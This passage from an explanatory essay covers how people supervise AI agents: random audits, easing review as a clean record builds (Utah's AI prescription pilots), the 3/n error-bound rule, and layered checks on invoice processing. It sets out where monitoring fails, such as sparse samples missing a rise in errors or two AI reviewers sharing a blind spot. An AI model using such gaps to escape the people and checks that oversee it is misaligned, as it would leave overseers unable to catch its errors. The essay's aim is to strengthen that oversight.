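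**Random audits.** Someone who audits a random 5% of an agent's work will find at most about 5% of its errors, so audits are mainly useful for estimating how many errors there are. They are a poor measure of how good the reviewer is. Jarmak points out that if 2% of items are defective, a sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one cuts the reviewer's measured detection rate from 100% to 50%. The office would learn more about how well its clerk catches errors from 40 planted errors than from several months of ordinary audits.

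### Loosening supervision as a record builds

A company may supervise a new agent closely at first, then supervise it less as it does well. Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions for acne is an unusually explicit example. In October 2026, the state authorised the pilot for an app from Nolla Health. Patients answer questions and scan their faces, and the AI decides whether to prescribe. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company on the pilot's stages.

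| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Two | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Three | Later patients | One physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, Nolla needs written approval from the state and has to meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

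A simple rule shows how much a clean record is worth. If an agent's true error rate is p, the chance that n cases in a row contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is the rule Lijo uses. At 95% confidence, the error rate could be as high as 3% after 100 cases with no errors, and 0.6% after 500. With one error, the limit is about 4.7/n, or just under 1% after 500 cases, so the record is still useful evidence after a single mistake.

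In the Utah pilot, the rule applies only to the target of no serious adverse events. Two physicians approve every prescription in the first stage, so a clean record there shows only that the AI is safe when two physicians check its work. Evidence about prescriptions that nobody checks beforehand begins in the second stage. If that stage covered 400 more patients without a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%. The rate may be much lower for acne treatment, which Nolla describes as low risk, but the evidence for that would come from what doctors already know about the drugs rather than from the pilot.

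The agreement target allows some disagreement, so it needs a different calculation. If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. If they agree in 475 of 500, it could be as high as about 7%. The target also has the same weakness as Jarmak's graders. If the standard treatment suited 95% of the people who applied, an AI that prescribed it to everyone would meet the target, and all its mistakes would affect the people who most needed a doctor.

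An earlier pilot in Utah is a reason to be cautious about records from elsewhere. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic's own data showed that the AI matched human doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended during the pilot's first five months, which would fall short of Nolla's target. The sample was small, Doctronic's physicians did the reviewing, and the two percentages may not count the same decisions. Even so, the 99% figure at launch was not a safe guide to what the reviewers would find.

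In April 2026, before those results came out, Utah's medical licensing board wrote a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). A month later, Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that designs like this make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

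Continuous review isn't obviously better for a long run of similar, mostly correct prescriptions, since people tend to stop looking closely at them. The objection is stronger when conditions can change between checks. A 10% sample of 1,000 prescriptions a month contains 100 cases. If the AI's error rate rose to 1%, there would be a 37% chance that the sample contained no errors, and the reviewer would miss the increase for at least another month.

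### Why a change weakens the record

The 3/n rule assumes that the next case comes from the same process as the last n. If the developer replaces the model, the record describes a system that the office no longer uses. The new model may be better on average and still fail on something the old one handled well. If the office has kept past invoices with their correct answers, it can quickly recover some of the lost evidence by running the new model on all of them. It should then supervise the model more closely for a while, because the saved cases can't include problems that only the new model causes.

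A new kind of case is harder to notice. Suppose an agent has handled 500 invoices without an error, but only ten came from abroad. Ten correct foreign invoices are compatible with an error rate of up to 26% on invoices of that kind. If the company then takes on a large foreign supplier, a manager who relies on the overall record will be far too confident.

Doctronic's pilot deals with this by keeping a separate record for each class of drug. A physician has to check the first 250 renewals in a class before the AI can renew those prescriptions by itself, and about 10% at random after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Even if all 250 were correct, the true error rate could still be 1.2%, and a drug class can include both easy and difficult patients. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes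 concerns about drugs whose doses need frequent adjustment and patients whose condition can change quickly.

Jarmak recommends the same approach for coding agents. An agent should gain authority over one class of actions at a time, and its record in one class should not count toward another. Some actions should always need approval. In the accounts office, 500 correct payments to known suppliers would be a reason to raise the limit on such payments, but not to let the agent change a supplier's bank details.

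A contract can help enforce this. Utah's agreement with Nolla (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) lasts 12 months and covers only the services in the company's proposal. All parties must sign any amendment. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm from the AI's output, which gives it a reason to look for errors that a sample would miss. An office that writes a similar agreement with a supplier of AI agents should specify that a new model version counts as a change.

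### What each method leaves to people

| Method | What the person still has to do | How errors escape |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and proofs | Decide what the work must satisfy, and read the statement | The specification is wrong or leaves something out |
| AI review | Settle the complaints, and judge whether the work was worth doing | Both AIs miss the same error |
| Attention by stakes | Set the limits, and review the most harmful or least reversible cases | The damage comes from cases that looked minor |
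| Loosening supervision | Decide when the record is long enough and when it no longer applies | The model or the cases change after checks have become rare |

The methods work better together, because each can catch some of the errors another misses. In the exception manager's example, the agent gets 200 of 10,000 invoices wrong. Suppose a mechanical check of amounts, order numbers and bank accounts stops 120 of those. An AI reviewer then flags half of the remaining 80, along with 2% of the correct invoices. The clerk receives 236 invoices, which take about 12 hours to check at three minutes each. About one in six is wrong, which is often enough to keep the clerk attentive.

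That leaves 40 errors among more than 9,600 unflagged invoices. The clerk could spend another 15 hours auditing 300 of them at random and would find about one error. This is an inefficient way to catch errors, but if the audit found five, the office would have good reason to suspect that the agent or the invoices had changed, and to go back to checking more.
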